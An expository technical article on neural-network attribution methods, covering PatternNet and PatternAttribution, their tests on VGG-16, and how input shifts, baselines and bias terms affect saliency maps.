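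$$\mathrm{cov}[x,y] = \pi_+\big(\mathrm{E}_+[xy] - \mathrm{E}_+[x]\,\mathrm{E}[y]\big) + (1-\pi_+)\big(\mathrm{E}_-[xy] - \mathrm{E}_-[x]\,\mathrm{E}[y]\big).$$

The covariance of the signal with $y$ splits in the same way. The two covariances are certain to match if they match within each regime, so Kindermans and colleagues require that. Substituting $a_+w^Tx$ for the signal in the positive part and solving gives

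$$a_+ = \frac{\mathrm{E}_+[xy] - \mathrm{E}_+[x]\,\mathrm{E}[y]}{w^T\mathrm{E}_+[xy] - w^T\mathrm{E}_+[x]\,\mathrm{E}[y]},$$

and $a_-$ has the same form with the other averages. The denominator only sets the scale, so that $w^Ta_+ = 1$. In the example with two regimes, the formula gives $a_+ = (1, 0)$ and $a_- = (1, 1)$, and nothing remains in the residual.

The numerator is not quite a covariance, because it subtracts the average output over all inputs rather than over those that turn the unit on. Rearranged, it reads

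$$\mathrm{cov}_+[x, y] + \mathrm{E}_+[x]\,\big(\mathrm{E}_+[y] - \mathrm{E}[y]\big).$$

The pattern therefore mixes the direction in which active inputs vary with the average active input. According to Kindermans and colleagues, the two-component estimator still solves the linear two-feature example, and it does if the distractor $\varepsilon$ averages zero. But if $\varepsilon$ averages 1 and $y$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the formula for $a_+$ gives $(2.5, 1.5)$, while the linear formula still gives $(1, 0)$ because a covariance ignores averages. At $y = 0.5$ the attribution becomes $(1.25, -0.75)$, so the feature that contains no signal gets a large score. The value of $\rho$ is still 1. The effect of a nonzero average matters inside a network, because the inputs to most layers are outputs of ReLUs and so average more than zero.

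### The backward pass

Once every unit has a pattern, a map takes one forward pass and one backward pass. The backward pass is the usual gradient computation with different numbers in place of the weights:

1. Run the image through the network and note which ReLUs are active.
2. Start at the unit for the chosen class with its output value, before the softmax that turns scores into probabilities.
3. Multiply that value by the unit's vector and pass the results down, one to each input. For PatternNet the vector is $a_+$. For PatternAttribution it is $w \odot a_+$, the weights and the pattern multiplied entry by entry.
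4. At each unit below, add up what arrives. If the unit's ReLU was inactive, replace the sum with zero.
5. Repeat from step 3 until the pixels.

The pattern $a_-$ never appears, because inactive units pass nothing on.

PatternNet estimates the signal in the same units as the data, so its output for an image is also an image. PatternAttribution computes how much each part of that signal contributed to the score. The two differ, for example, in a linear model whose weights are still $(1, -1)$ but whose signal lies in the second feature with a negative sign, so that $a = (0, -1)$. For an output of 0.5, PatternNet returns $(0, -0.5)$ because the signal lowers the second feature, while PatternAttribution returns $(0, 0.5)$ because lowering that feature raises the output.

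PatternAttribution is also a form of deep Taylor decomposition, with the estimated distractor, $x_0 = x - a_+w^Tx$, as its root point. The deep Taylor formula then gives $w \odot a_+$ times the relevance, which is what step 3 computes. Since $w^Ta_+ = 1$, each active unit passes down exactly the relevance it received. In a deep network, though, the map need not satisfy completeness, because a pattern is a fixed vector that assigns shares even to lower units that are inactive for this image, and step 4 discards those shares. In 2016, Kindermans and colleagues avoided this loss with the $a^+$-rule, which rescales the direction over the active inputs for each image, but the 2017 method drops the rescaling.

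In *Software and application patterns for explanation methods* (2019), Maximilian Alber, who worked on the method, implements PatternAttribution as a short extension of PatternNet that multiplies the stored patterns by the weights. Each map needs one backward pass, compared with 32 for his version of integrated gradients. He displays PatternNet's output in the colour range of the original image and PatternAttribution's as a heat map. DeConvNet and Guided Backprop are also supposed to reconstruct a signal, but they fail to reproduce colours, so he shows their output as heat maps too.

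Like the gradient, both methods assign zero attribution when a saturated unit blocks the only path. Schwarzenberg and Castle (2020) show this with a small network in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients*. A hidden unit computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - (x_1 - x_2))$ and the output is $1 - h$, so the output equals $x_1 - x_2$ up to 1 and then stays at 1. The data are those of the two-feature example over a wider range, and the patterns are roughly $(-1, 0)$ for the hidden unit and −1 for the output unit. At the input $(2.5, 2)$ the output is 0.5. PatternAttribution multiplies this by $(-1)(-1) = 1$ and then by $(-1, 1) \odot (-1, 0) = (1, 0)$, which gives the correct $(0.5, 0)$. At $(3.5, 2)$ the output is 1, but the hidden unit is inactive, so both features get zero attribution.

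To solve this, Schwarzenberg and Castle replace the gradient in integrated gradients with PatternAttribution's backward pass. This gives the first feature a score on the plateau and leaves the second near zero. But multiplying by each feature's distance from the baseline puts the distractor back into the score, which they don't discuss. For a linear model, their method equals integrated gradients times the pattern. In the two-feature example, this product is $(2.5, 0)$. The signal contributes only 0.5 of the first feature's score, and the distractor inside that feature contributes the other 2.

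### Tests on VGG-16

Kindermans and colleagues tested the estimators on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. The network was pretrained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They fitted the patterns on the first half of the training images and the readouts $v$ on the second half. All reported results come from the 50,000 validation images, which were not used in either step. Fitting the patterns requires only averages, with no iterative training, and took three to four hours on four GPUs, whereas training such a network takes days.

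They first computed $\rho$ layer by layer and compared the estimators with random directions, which remove almost none of the correlation. The filter-based estimator did reasonably well in the first layer, where weights and patterns apparently resemble each other, but in higher layers it was little better than a random direction. This is the paper's strongest evidence that the first objection applies to real networks as well as to two-feature examples, because a unit's weights are a very poor guide to how its input changes when its output changes. Both learned estimators scored much higher throughout. They were about equal in nearly all the convolutional layers, and the two-component estimator was better in the dense ones.

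The learned estimators' higher score is unsurprising, however, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them from the same criterion, $\rho$. On the images used for fitting, the defining equation makes the covariance between residual and output exactly zero. Scoring the estimators on new images checks whether the averages carry over to other photographs, but it can't show that the patterns are the signal. The correlation that the linear estimator left in the dense layers is harder to explain, because by construction its residual should be uncorrelated with a unit's value before the ReLU. Perhaps the fit did not carry over to new images, or the test used the value after the ReLU, which does correlate with a residual like $-|y|/2$.

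The other experiment used image degradation to evaluate whole attribution maps. Kindermans and colleagues divided each image into patches of 9 by 9 pixels and ranked the patches by their total attribution. They then replaced the 100 top-ranked patches, about a sixth of the image, one at a time with each patch's average colour and measured how far the network's confidence in its original class fell. With a good attribution, confidence should fall quickly.

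The two-component estimator, which is PatternAttribution, produced the fastest fall by a wide margin. The identity, which does not remove distractors, came second, followed by the filter-based estimator, the linear estimator and random order. The linear estimator ranked below the filter-based one here, although it had done clearly better on $\rho$.

This result fits the theory poorly. If finding each unit's signal made a map good, the linear estimator should have come second. Its weakness in the dense layers may explain why it didn't, because every score passes through those layers first and an error there affects the whole map. But in that case a good average $\rho$ doesn't guarantee a good map, and we can't credit PatternAttribution's success to its $\rho$ either. Erasing patches also makes an image look unnatural, which can lower the network's confidence by itself.

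Schwarzenberg and Castle repeated the degradation test on the same network and the same 50,000 images, using ready-made patterns from a public code library. PatternAttribution again beat gradient times input, the equivalent of the identity estimator. But it did only about as well as Guided Backprop and several methods that average gradients over many inputs, including a version of SmoothGrad. Schwarzenberg and Castle's own hybrid method did best, although they caution that its settings, unlike PatternAttribution's, could be tuned.

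The two experiments are compatible. Kindermans and colleagues used the filter-based estimator, whose attributions follow the $w^2$-rule, to represent the assumption behind Guided Backprop. They did not test Guided Backprop's own maps, so the wide margin they reported was over the $w^2$-rule. Guided Backprop also discards negative signals at every ReLU, and with that step included it ranks patches as well as PatternAttribution does, without learning from data.

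PatternNet's pictures looked closer to the original photographs than those of DeConvNet and Guided Backprop, and PatternAttribution's heat maps looked crisper than those from the other estimators. Harbecke and colleagues also applied PatternAttribution to text, using a network that classifies Amazon reviews as positive or negative from pairs of adjacent words. They scored each word by adding up the scores of the numbers that encode it. Word pairs with a clear sentiment received large scores, and words such as "the" received small ones. These scores are sensible, but there are only a few examples and no comparison with another method, so they don't show that the sensible scores result from learning the patterns. Researchers later disputed whether such maps explain the network's decision at all.

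### One unit at a time

The derivation also does not address what happens when units overlap. Kindermans and colleagues fit each unit's pattern separately and add the results in the backward pass. The 2016 abstract called the independence of neurons a simplifying assumption, and the 2017 method still relies on it.

Suppose two hidden units both copy the same positive input feature $x$, and the output is their average, $y = x$. When the output rises by 1, both hidden units rise by 1, so the output's pattern is $(1, 1)$. PatternNet passes $y$ to each hidden unit, each passes $y$ on to the input, and the input receives $2y$, twice the true signal. With ten such units it would receive ten times the signal. Rescaling the picture removes only a factor shared by all features. Networks copy some features more often than others, so features that many units detect will still look stronger than features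 that few units detect. PatternAttribution avoids this error because it also multiplies by the output weights, which are $1/2$ each, so the input receives $y/2$ through each hidden unit and $y$ in total.

Haufe and colleagues' formula for several outputs, $A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat s}^{-1}$, corrects for such overlap. The inverse of $\Sigma_{\hat s}$ accounts for how the outputs covary, so units with related outputs share the signal between them. Fitting each unit alone amounts to setting the covariances between outputs to zero, which is unlikely to be true in a layer of VGG-16, where hundreds or thousands of units respond to the same image.

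## How can a constant shift change the map but not the model?

The second objection needs no assumptions about signal and distractor. It starts from the choice of how to encode the data as numbers, which anyone training a network has to make. A greyscale image can be encoded with values from 0 for black to 1 for white, or from −1 for black to 0 for white. The picture is the same either way, and one can convert a network from the first encoding to the second without retraining it or changing any of its predictions. In their paper on input shifts, Kindermans and colleagues converted a network in this way and found that several of its saliency maps changed.

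### Moving the shift into the bias

A unit in the first layer computes $z = w^Tx + b$. Add the same vector $m$ to every input, and change the unit's bias to $b' = b - w^Tm$. The unit then computes

$$w^T(x + m) + b' = w^Tx + w^Tm + b - w^Tm = z,$$

exactly as before. If every first-layer unit gets a new bias in this way, the later layers receive the same numbers as before and need no adjustment. Writing $f_1$ for the original network and $f_2$ for the converted one, we have $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every possible $x$, not only for the images in the dataset. Differentiating both sides with respect to $x$ shows that the gradients also agree at corresponding inputs. The two networks have identical weights and differ only in their first-layer biases.

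If a single unit has weights $(2, -1)$ and no bias, shifting both inputs by −1 requires a new bias of $0 - (-2 + 1) = 1$ to keep the output unchanged.

| | Original | Shifted |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (0.5, 0.2) | (−0.5, −0.8) |
| Bias | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Gradient | (2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Gradient times input | (1.0, −0.2) | (−1.0, 0.8) |

The output and the gradient stay the same, but both scores from gradient times input change sign. Before the shift, the first feature seems to support the output and the second to oppose it, and after the shift these roles are reversed. The scores and the bias still sum to the output, since $-1.0 + 0.8 + 1 = 0.8$, but the map leaves out the bias of 1 because it isn't a feature.

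In any network, the shift adds $g \odot m$ to the map, where $g$ is the gradient. Here that is $(-2, 1)$. If the shift is uniform and very large, this term is much larger than the rest, and the map is approximately the gradient multiplied by a constant.

### Two encodings of the same digits

Kindermans and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU units each on the MNIST digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. They used stochastic gradient descent for ten epochs. They then set $m$ to −1 at every pixel, which moves the values into the range from −1 to 0, and computed the second network's biases from the formula. Both networks classify 98.3 per cent of the digits correctly. The derivation holds for any weights, so a more accurate classifier would have behaved in the same way.

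They compared the two networks' heat maps for the same digits:

| Method | Map after the uniform shift | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Same | The derivatives are equal at corresponding inputs |
| Guided Backprop | Same | It uses only the weights, the active units and the signs of the returning signal |
| PatternNet | Same | It uses the patterns in place of the weights |
| Gradient times input | Different | It multiplies the gradient by the shifted pixel values |
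| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | Different | The image moves but the baseline does not |
| Integrated gradients, minimum-pixel baseline | Same | The baseline moves with the image |
| LRP, z-rule | Different | Its root point stays at zero |
| PatternAttribution | Same | It uses the weights and the patterns, but not the pixel values |
| SmoothGrad | Depends on the method it averages | Noisy copies of the image shift along with it |

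Gradient times input gives almost complementary maps for the two encodings. In the first, black pixels have the value 0, so the background gets a score of zero and the digit's strokes get the gradient. In the second, white pixels have the value 0, so the brightest parts of the strokes get a score of zero and the black background gets the gradient with its sign reversed.

Some of these background scores come from weights that still have their random starting values after training. Some pixels near the border of MNIST images are black in every training image. Their value is always 0 in the first encoding, so training never changes the weights attached to them unless it penalizes large weights. Gradient times input multiplies the gradient at these pixels by 0 in the first encoding, so the random weights only affect the map in the second, where the pixels are nonzero.

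Kindermans and colleagues add that gradients and signal methods pass the test only because the two networks have identical weights. They expect these methods to fail on networks with different weights, even if the networks agree on every input. They are right about Guided Backprop, because its treatment of negative signals depends on how a network computes its function. But the gradient depends only on the function itself, so if $f_2(x + m) = f_1(x)$ for every $x$, the gradients match whatever the weights are.

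### When the reference point moves with the data

Integrated gradients multiplies each feature's distance from the baseline by the average gradient along the line from the baseline to the input. If the baseline $x'$ shifts together with the input, the distances and the gradients along that line stay the same. The second network at $x + m$ with baseline $x' + m$ therefore has the same map as the first at $x$ with baseline $x'$.

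A baseline fixed at zero breaks this correspondence. Zero in the second network corresponds to the input $-m$ in the first, which for a shift of −1 is an image with the value 1 everywhere. The zero baseline is therefore an all-black picture in one encoding and an all-white picture in the other. For the single unit above, the attributions change from $(1.0, -0.2)$ to $(-1.0, 0.8)$, as they did with gradient times input. Checking completeness would not reveal the change, because both pairs satisfy it. They sum to 0.8 and −0.2, which equal the unit's output minus its output at the baseline (0 in the first case and 1 in the second).

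Kindermans and colleagues tested an alternative baseline, an image filled with the smallest pixel value in the dataset. This value is 0 in the first encoding and −1 in the second, so the baseline is black in both. For the single unit, the distances from the baseline are $(0.5, 0.2)$ in either encoding, so the attributions remain $(1.0, -0.2)$.

The choice of reference point also affects the map when the input is not shifted. Kindermans and colleagues used integrated gradients and deep Taylor decomposition to explain VGG-16's classifications of photographs, trying two reference points for each method. With both methods, the two reference points produced visibly different maps.

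LRP's z-rule is deep Taylor decomposition with the root point at zero. The shift affects only the last step of its backward pass. Everything above the first layer is identical in the two networks, so each first-layer unit receives the same relevance, and only the division of that relevance among the pixels changes. How it changes depends on what happens to the bias. If the bias keeps its share, the z-rule equals gradient times input and the single unit's inputs receive $(-1.0, 0.8)$. The shift paper prints the rule with $w^Tx$ alone in the denominator, which leaves no share for the bias. The inputs then have to absorb it:

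$$\frac{(-1.0,\; 0.8)}{-0.2} \times 0.8 = (4.0,\; -3.2).$$

These scores sum to the output of 0.8, as the scores before the shift did, but they are four and sixteen times as large.

SmoothGrad averages a map over noisy copies of the image, and adding noise to a shifted image gives the same result as shifting a noisy image. So with the same noise, each copy given to the second network is a shifted version of a copy given to the first. If the underlying method gives both copies the same map, the averages agree. If its maps differ by $g \odot m$, the averages differ by the average gradient times $m$. As expected, SmoothGrad's maps in the experiments stayed the same when it averaged gradients, Guided Backprop, PatternAttribution or integrated gradients with the minimum-pixel baseline, and they changed when it averaged gradient times input, LRP or integrated gradients with the zero baseline.

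### A checkerboard

The shift must be the same for every image, but it can vary from pixel to pixel. Kindermans and colleagues next added a checkerboard image to every digit. The minimum-pixel baseline fails here because it is a single number and cannot match a shift that varies across the image.

For example, suppose the single unit's inputs originally range from 0 to 1, and we shift only the first by −1. The bias becomes 2, the input becomes $(-0.5, 0.2)$ and the output is still 0.8. The smallest value in the data is now −1, so the baseline is $(-1, -1)$. A baseline of −1 is right for the first feature, which never falls below −1, but too low by 1 for the second, which never falls below 0. The distances from the baseline become $(0.5, 1.2)$ and the attributions $(1.0, -1.2)$. The second feature's score is six times what it was, although nothing about that feature has changed.

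On MNIST, the same error occurs in every square where the shift is higher than in its neighbours, so the checkerboard appears in the maps from gradient times input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline. Of the attribution methods tested, only PatternAttribution produced the same map as before the shift.

Integrated gradients would have passed the checkerboard test with a slightly different baseline. If each pixel's baseline is the smallest value that pixel takes in the dataset, rather than the smallest value of any pixel, the baseline shifts by $m$ at every position and the distance between input and baseline stays the same. The test therefore exposes a problem with two particular baselines rather than with integrated gradients in general.

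The experiment also depends on the type of network. The paper calls its network convolutional but describes a fully connected one, in which every first-layer unit has its own bias and its own weight for each pixel. A convolutional layer applies the same weights at many positions and has one bias for all of them. That bias can absorb a uniform shift, except at the edges if the layer pads the image with zeros. It generally can't absorb a checkerboard, because $w^Tm$ then varies from position to position. An extra layer in front that subtracts $m$ would let a convolutional network handle such a shift.

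Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, includes the uniform version of the test as its input-invariance metric. The metric shifts the data and the model's bias together, by −1 by default, and returns "True" if the attributions stay unchanged. It accepts only a single constant as the shift. Integrated gradients with a minimum-pixel baseline should therefore pass if the user recomputes the baseline after the shift, and the metric would not detect its failure on a checkerboard.

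### A cat

The checkerboard shows that a shift can distort a map. Kindermans and colleagues next asked whether someone could choose a shift that would produce a particular map, and picked a hand-drawn cat as the target.

Let $\hat x$ be one chosen digit, $g$ the first network's gradient at that digit, and $\hat s$ the map that gradient times input should produce, here the cat. The shifted digit is $\hat x + m$, and the gradient there is still $g$. The condition is therefore $g \odot (\hat x + m) = \hat s$, and solving it pixel by pixel gives

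$$m = \frac{\hat s}{g} - \hat x.$$

For the single unit, suppose the desired map is $(1, 1)$, which makes the two features look equally helpful. Dividing it by the gradient gives the shifted input, $(0.5, -1)$, and subtracting the original input $(0.5, 0.2)$ gives the shift, $(0, -1.2)$. The bias becomes −1.2. The output is still $1 + 1 - 1.2 = 0.8$, but the map is now $(1, 1)$.

With this formula, the shifted digit equals $\hat s / g$, so the original digit no longer appears in either the input or the map. To keep the digit visible, Kindermans and colleagues clipped every entry of $m$ to between −0.3 and 0.3. Clipping also limits the shift at pixels where the gradient is close to zero, since dividing by it would make the shift enormous. With clipping, however, the map only approximates the target. In the single-unit example, the shift becomes $(0, -0.3)$ and the map becomes $(1.0, 0.1)$,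 so the second score has changed sign but is far from 1.

Where drawing a line of the cat would take a shift beyond the 0.3 limit, the clipped shift adds $0.3\,|g|$ to the map, with the sign needed for the drawing. Outside the cat, where the target is zero, the shift subtracts at most 0.3 from the digit's pixels. A white stroke there still has a value of 0.7, so the digit remains in the map along with the cat.

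The same $m$ then applies to every image, but the formula guarantees a cat only in the map for $\hat x$. In a linear model the gradient is the same for every input, so an unclipped shift would add the same picture to every map. In a ReLU network, a different digit activates different units and so has a different gradient, which distorts the cat to varying degrees.

The formula is designed for gradient times input, but the cat also appeared in the maps from LRP and from integrated gradients with either baseline. PatternAttribution's map was again unaffected.

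Anyone looking at these maps would notice that something was wrong. Kindermans and colleagues were more worried about audio and language models, where a person can't check a map at a glance and a misleading shift could also arise by accident. They point out that normalising the data to counter the shift would restore many of the methods. For example, subtracting each pixel's average over the dataset removes any constant $m$ before the network receives the image. But a different transformation might need a different correction, and they did not want to rely on solving each case separately.

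### Is PatternAttribution invariant by construction?

Only one attribution method passed all of these tests, and six of the shift paper's eight authors had helped to invent it. Kindermans and colleagues call PatternAttribution input invariant "by construction", on the grounds that its patterns come from the covariance of the data, which does not change when one adds a constant. This is true of the linear pattern, $a = \mathrm{cov}[x, y]/\mathrm{var}(y)$. But for units followed by a ReLU, the method uses a pattern fitted to the inputs that turn the unit on, and the formula printed for it in both the shift paper and Kindermans and colleagues' PatternNet paper is not a covariance. Its numerator is

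$$N = \mathrm{E}_+[xy] - \mathrm{E}_+[x]\,\mathrm{E}[y],$$

where $\mathrm{E}_+$ averages over the inputs that turn the unit on and $\mathrm{E}$ over all inputs. The pattern is $N/(w^TN)$.

Neither paper substitutes a shifted input into this formula, but doing so takes one line. The bias compensation keeps $y$ the same and leaves the same inputs active, so

$$\mathrm{E}_+[(x+m)y] - \mathrm{E}_+[x+m]\,\mathrm{E}[y] = N + m\,\big(\mathrm{E}_+[y] - \mathrm{E}[y]\big).$$

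The extra term disappears only if the average output over active inputs equals the average over all inputs. For a unit that is sometimes off, the average over active inputs is always higher, because the inputs that turn the unit off have lower values of $y$. So a refitted pattern contains some of the shift, and it changes unless $m$ is parallel to $N$.

The effect can be large. Suppose the inputs to the unit with weights $(2, -1)$ are

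$$x = (0.5,\, 0)\,y + (1,\, 2)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $y$ is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and $\varepsilon$ is an independent distractor that averages zero. The input $(0.5, 0.2)$ has $y = 0.8$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Before the shift, $N = (1/6, 0)$. The formula gives the true pattern, $(0.5, 0)$, and PatternAttribution returns $(0.8, 0)$. Now shift both features by −1. Since $\mathrm{E}_+[y] = 0.5$ and $\mathrm{E}[y] = 0$, the numerator becomes $(1/6 - 1/2,\, -1/2) = (-1/3, -1/2)$. Dividing by $w^TN = -1/6$ gives the pattern $(2, 3)$, and the attribution becomes $(3.2, -2.4)$. It still sums to 0.8, but the second feature, which contains no signal, now has a large negative score.

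In MNIST, a border pixel that is black in every image never varies, so its entry in any pattern should be zero. The formula gives zero when pixels are encoded from 0 to 1, but when they are encoded from −1 to 0, the pixel's entry in $N$ is $-(\mathrm{E}_+[y] - \mathrm{E}[y])$, which is not zero. This prediction is easy to check, because refitting the patterns to the shifted digits should give the blank border nonzero scores. The problem is confined to the first layer, because the inputs to all higher layers are the same in both networks.

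The quality measure $\rho$ does not detect the problem, because the refitted patterns still match the total covariance of $x$ and $y$. The shift adds one term to the part of this covariance for active inputs and another to the part for the remaining inputs, and these terms cancel only when the two parts are added.

Replacing $\mathrm{E}[y]$ with $\mathrm{E}_+[y]$ in the numerator and denominator solves the problem. The numerator is then the covariance of $x$ and $y$ among active inputs, which doesn't change when a constant is added to $x$, and the example gives $(0.5, 0)$ in both encodings. However, the repaired patterns leave out any feature that is always 1 when the unit is on and always 0 when it is off. Such a feature doesn't vary within either group, so its covariance with $y$ is zero in both. It then remains in the residual, where it is correlated with the output, and the estimator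 no longer achieves a perfect $\rho$.

The software follows the printed formula. *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018) introduced *iNNvestigate*, a library for explaining neural networks, and describes it as containing the reference implementations of PatternNet and PatternAttribution. The SignXAI toolkit includes a copy of the library's pattern code. For the ReLU pattern, this code averages $x$ and $xy$ over the active inputs but averages $y$ over all inputs, so it centres with $\mathrm{E}[y]$ and its patterns change under a shift. It also computes $y$ without the bias, which is harmless because a constant added to $y$ cancels in the numerator. The code's linear option uses all inputs for every average, which gives an ordinary covariance, so its patterns do not change under a shift.

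PatternAttribution's maps most likely stayed the same in the experiments because the researchers fitted the patterns once, on the original digits, and used them for both networks. The shift paper doesn't say whether they refitted the patterns, but it attributes PatternNet's invariance to the two networks having the same weights and patterns, which fits this explanation. Using the linear formula would also have kept the maps the same. In either case, the result is correct for the patterns used, but it doesn't extend to someone who has only the second network and its shifted data and fits the ReLU patterns from scratch.

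## Is invariance to input shifts a fair requirement?

Someone who asks why a network classified a digit as a 4 rarely cares whether the software stored black as 0 or as −1. If the attribution map depends on that choice, part of what it shows had no influence on the prediction. Kindermans and colleagues worry most about fields such as medicine, where wrongly marking a feature as important can cause harm. They call input invariance a prerequisite for reliable attribution, so a method could meet it and still be wrong.

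Input invariance is a stronger requirement than implementation invariance. If we treat the step that adds $m$ as part of the second network, the combined model computes the same function of the original pixels as the first network. Implementation invariance therefore requires the same map for both, and gradient times input meets this requirement because both maps are $g \odot x$. The maps differ only if one applies the method after the shift, with the shifted numbers as the features. Input invariance requires the map to be the same whether one applies the method before or after the shift.

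### What does zero mean?

One objection is that the two networks are different functions of the numbers they receive, so they need not have the same attribution map. For example, given the input $(0.5, 0.2)$, the unit with weights $(2, -1)$ outputs 0.8 if its bias is 0 and 1.8 if its bias is 1.

Zero may also be meaningful in only one of the two encodings. In Ancona and colleagues' forecast, $C = 1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, an input of zero means no investment. With investments of 1,000 and 10, gradient times input gives 1,050 and 100. If an accountant instead records the first investment as the excess over 950, and adds 997.5 to the formula to keep the forecast the same, the scores become 52.5 and 100 and the ranking flips. Both rankings are correct, because the whole first investment contributes 1,050 and its last 50 contribute 52.5.

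A changed map can therefore be correct when the question has changed, but users of image classifiers don't usually know that they have changed it. The accountant chose 950, whereas people who pick a pixel encoding are seldom thinking about explanations. Some quantities also have no natural zero. *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011), which studies how to divide a change in a known function among its variables, gives the example of temperature, which has different zeros in Celsius and Fahrenheit. Black is arguably a natural zero for light, but then the explanation should measure from black regardless of which number represents it.

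### Moving the baseline with the data

Integrated gradients lets the user choose the point to measure from. Sun and Sundararajan's main example shows why that point has to move with the data. A firm buys a good abroad, and its spending is the quantity times the price times the exchange rate. From one quarter to the next, the quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. The task is to determine how much of the increase of 86 is due to each factor.

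Multiplying each change by the derivative at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. Integrated gradients, which economists call the Aumann-Shapley method, gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1 when the earlier quarter is the baseline, and these do add up to 86. If the firm records prices as the excess over 1, the two prices become 0 and 11, and the attributions stay the same. Applying integrated gradients to shifted images with the baseline still at zero is like converting only the later quarter's price, which nobody would do.

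Economists who study how to share the cost of a joint project had already turned this into an axiom, and Sun and Sundararajan adopted it six years before the shift paper. Affine scale invariance concerns a function $f$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$. Re-encode feature $j$ as $c\,x_j + d$, and let $\tilde f$ be the function that undoes the change before computing $f$. The axiom requires every feature's attribution to stay the same:

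$$A_i(x,\, x',\, f) = A_i(\tilde x,\, \tilde x',\, \tilde f), \qquad \tilde x_j = c\,x_j + d, \quad \tilde x'_j = c\,x'_j + d.$$

With $c = 1$ this is an input shift. The axiom applies to one feature at a time, so applying it repeatedly covers the checkerboard and cat shifts as well. Integrated gradients satisfies it because $d$ cancels in the distance $\tilde x_j - \tilde x'_j$, while $c$ multiplies the distance and divides the derivative. By this standard, integrated gradients did not fail the shift test, because the experiments that kept the baseline at zero used a black reference image for the original inputs and a white one for the shifted inputs.

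The theory of integrated gradients also uses the axiom. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) applies uniqueness theorems from cost sharing, where everyone's demand starts from zero. To do this, it shifts each attribution problem so that the baseline is zero, which is valid only if shifts don't change the attributions. Under some technical conditions, integrated gradients is then the only method that satisfies affine scale invariance and four other axioms.

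Replacing one of the four axioms with another singles out a different method, which Sundararajan and Najmi call Baseline Shapley. It switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time, and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders. For the function $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input $(5, 1)$ with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients attributes 180 to $x_1$ and 36 to $x_2$, while Baseline Shapley attributes 170 and 46. Both methods are invariant to input shifts, so shift invariance can't be used to choose between them.

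It doesn't determine the baseline either. Sundararajan and Najmi see this choice as a way to fit the explanation to its audience. For example, an applicant who has been refused a loan may only want to hear about things they can change, so the baseline can use the applicant's own age, which gives age a score of zero. When no baseline stands out, Sundararajan and Najmi suggest averaging over many baselines drawn at random from a distribution such as the data.

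Kindermans and colleagues knew that the right baseline would rescue integrated gradients, since they tested one that survived a uniform shift. Their complaint is that the method leaves the choice to the user, who may not understand its consequences. This is a fair complaint about practice. Many plausible rules for picking a baseline work for some re-encodings and fail for others, even if the user recomputes the baseline each time:

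| Baseline | Moves with a uniform shift | Moves with a checkerboard shift | Moves when all values change sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at every pixel | No | No | Yes |
| Smallest value in the dataset | Yes | No | No |
| Smallest value of each pixel | Yes | Yes | No |
| Blurred copy of the input | Yes, away from the edges | No | Yes |
| Average value of each pixel | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A particular image from the dataset | Yes | Yes | Yes |

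The minimum fails in the last column because changing the sign turns the darkest value into the brightest. Gradient times input and LRP's z-rule don't let users choose a baseline, but users can get the same effect by encoding the data so that zero represents the intended reference point.

### Credit in the bias

A third way to look at the shift is as bookkeeping. In the single-unit example, it moves a contribution of 1 from the inputs to the bias, which the map leaves out. If the map also showed the bias's contribution, a reader could see that the 1 had moved there.

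Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, add this column for every unit in the network. They prove that the output of a ReLU network with biases $b$ is exactly

$$f(x; b) = \nabla_x f^T x + \nabla_b f^T b.$$

The first term is the sum of the scores from gradient times input. The second has one entry for each bias, which is the bias multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to it. An input shift moves credit from one term to the other. Let $\delta_k$ be the derivative of the output with respect to the bias of first-layer unit $k$, and $w_k$ that unit's weights, so that the gradient at the pixels is $g = \sum_k \delta_k w_k$. The inputs gain $g^Tm$ in total. Each first-layer bias falls by $w_k^Tm$, so together the biases lose

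$$\sum_k \delta_k\, w_k^T m = g^T m.$$

The entries for all higher layers stay the same.

The biases can account for a large part of the output. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, a 2024 technical review, cites an experiment in which a model using only its bias term still classified more than 30 per cent of test images correctly on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, where guessing would get 1 per cent right. The biases can help distinguish between images because their contribution depends on which units are active, which varies from image to image. Srinivas and Fleuret add that many networks also contain implicit biases, such as the running averages that batch normalisation layers subtract, and that these are often much larger than the explicit ones.

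Full gradients also differ from integrated gradients when a network saturates. For $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the input, while full gradients attribute it to the constant 1 at the front of the formula and give the input nothing. Full gradients don't require a baseline, but a user who wanted to know about the input learns only that small changes to it have no effect.

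Reporting the bias reveals the shift but does not make the explanation invariant. The bias entry for our unit is 0 in one encoding and 1 in the other, so the full-gradient representation changes. FullGrad, the saliency map that Srinivas and Fleuret build from it for convolutional networks, changes too. FullGrad takes absolute values of the input and bias terms, rescales them, enlarges them to the size of the image and adds them up. The absolute values prevent a gain in one term from cancelling a loss in another. Even if the signs were kept, the gains and losses would cancel only in total, not at each pixel. The 2024 review also notes that in practice FullGrad leaves out the biases of fully connected layers, so the finished map lacks the completeness that the theory provides.

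Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that failures like those in the shift paper may be unavoidable. They prove that no saliency map can satisfy both completeness and a property they call weak dependence, which requires the map to stay the same while the input stays in a region where the network is a single linear function. This is because a linear model of $D$ features has $D$ weights and a bias, but a map has only $D$ scores. They illustrate the conflict with a function that equals $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both exceed 1. With a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. The feature with the higher score changes, even though the same linear formula applies at both points.

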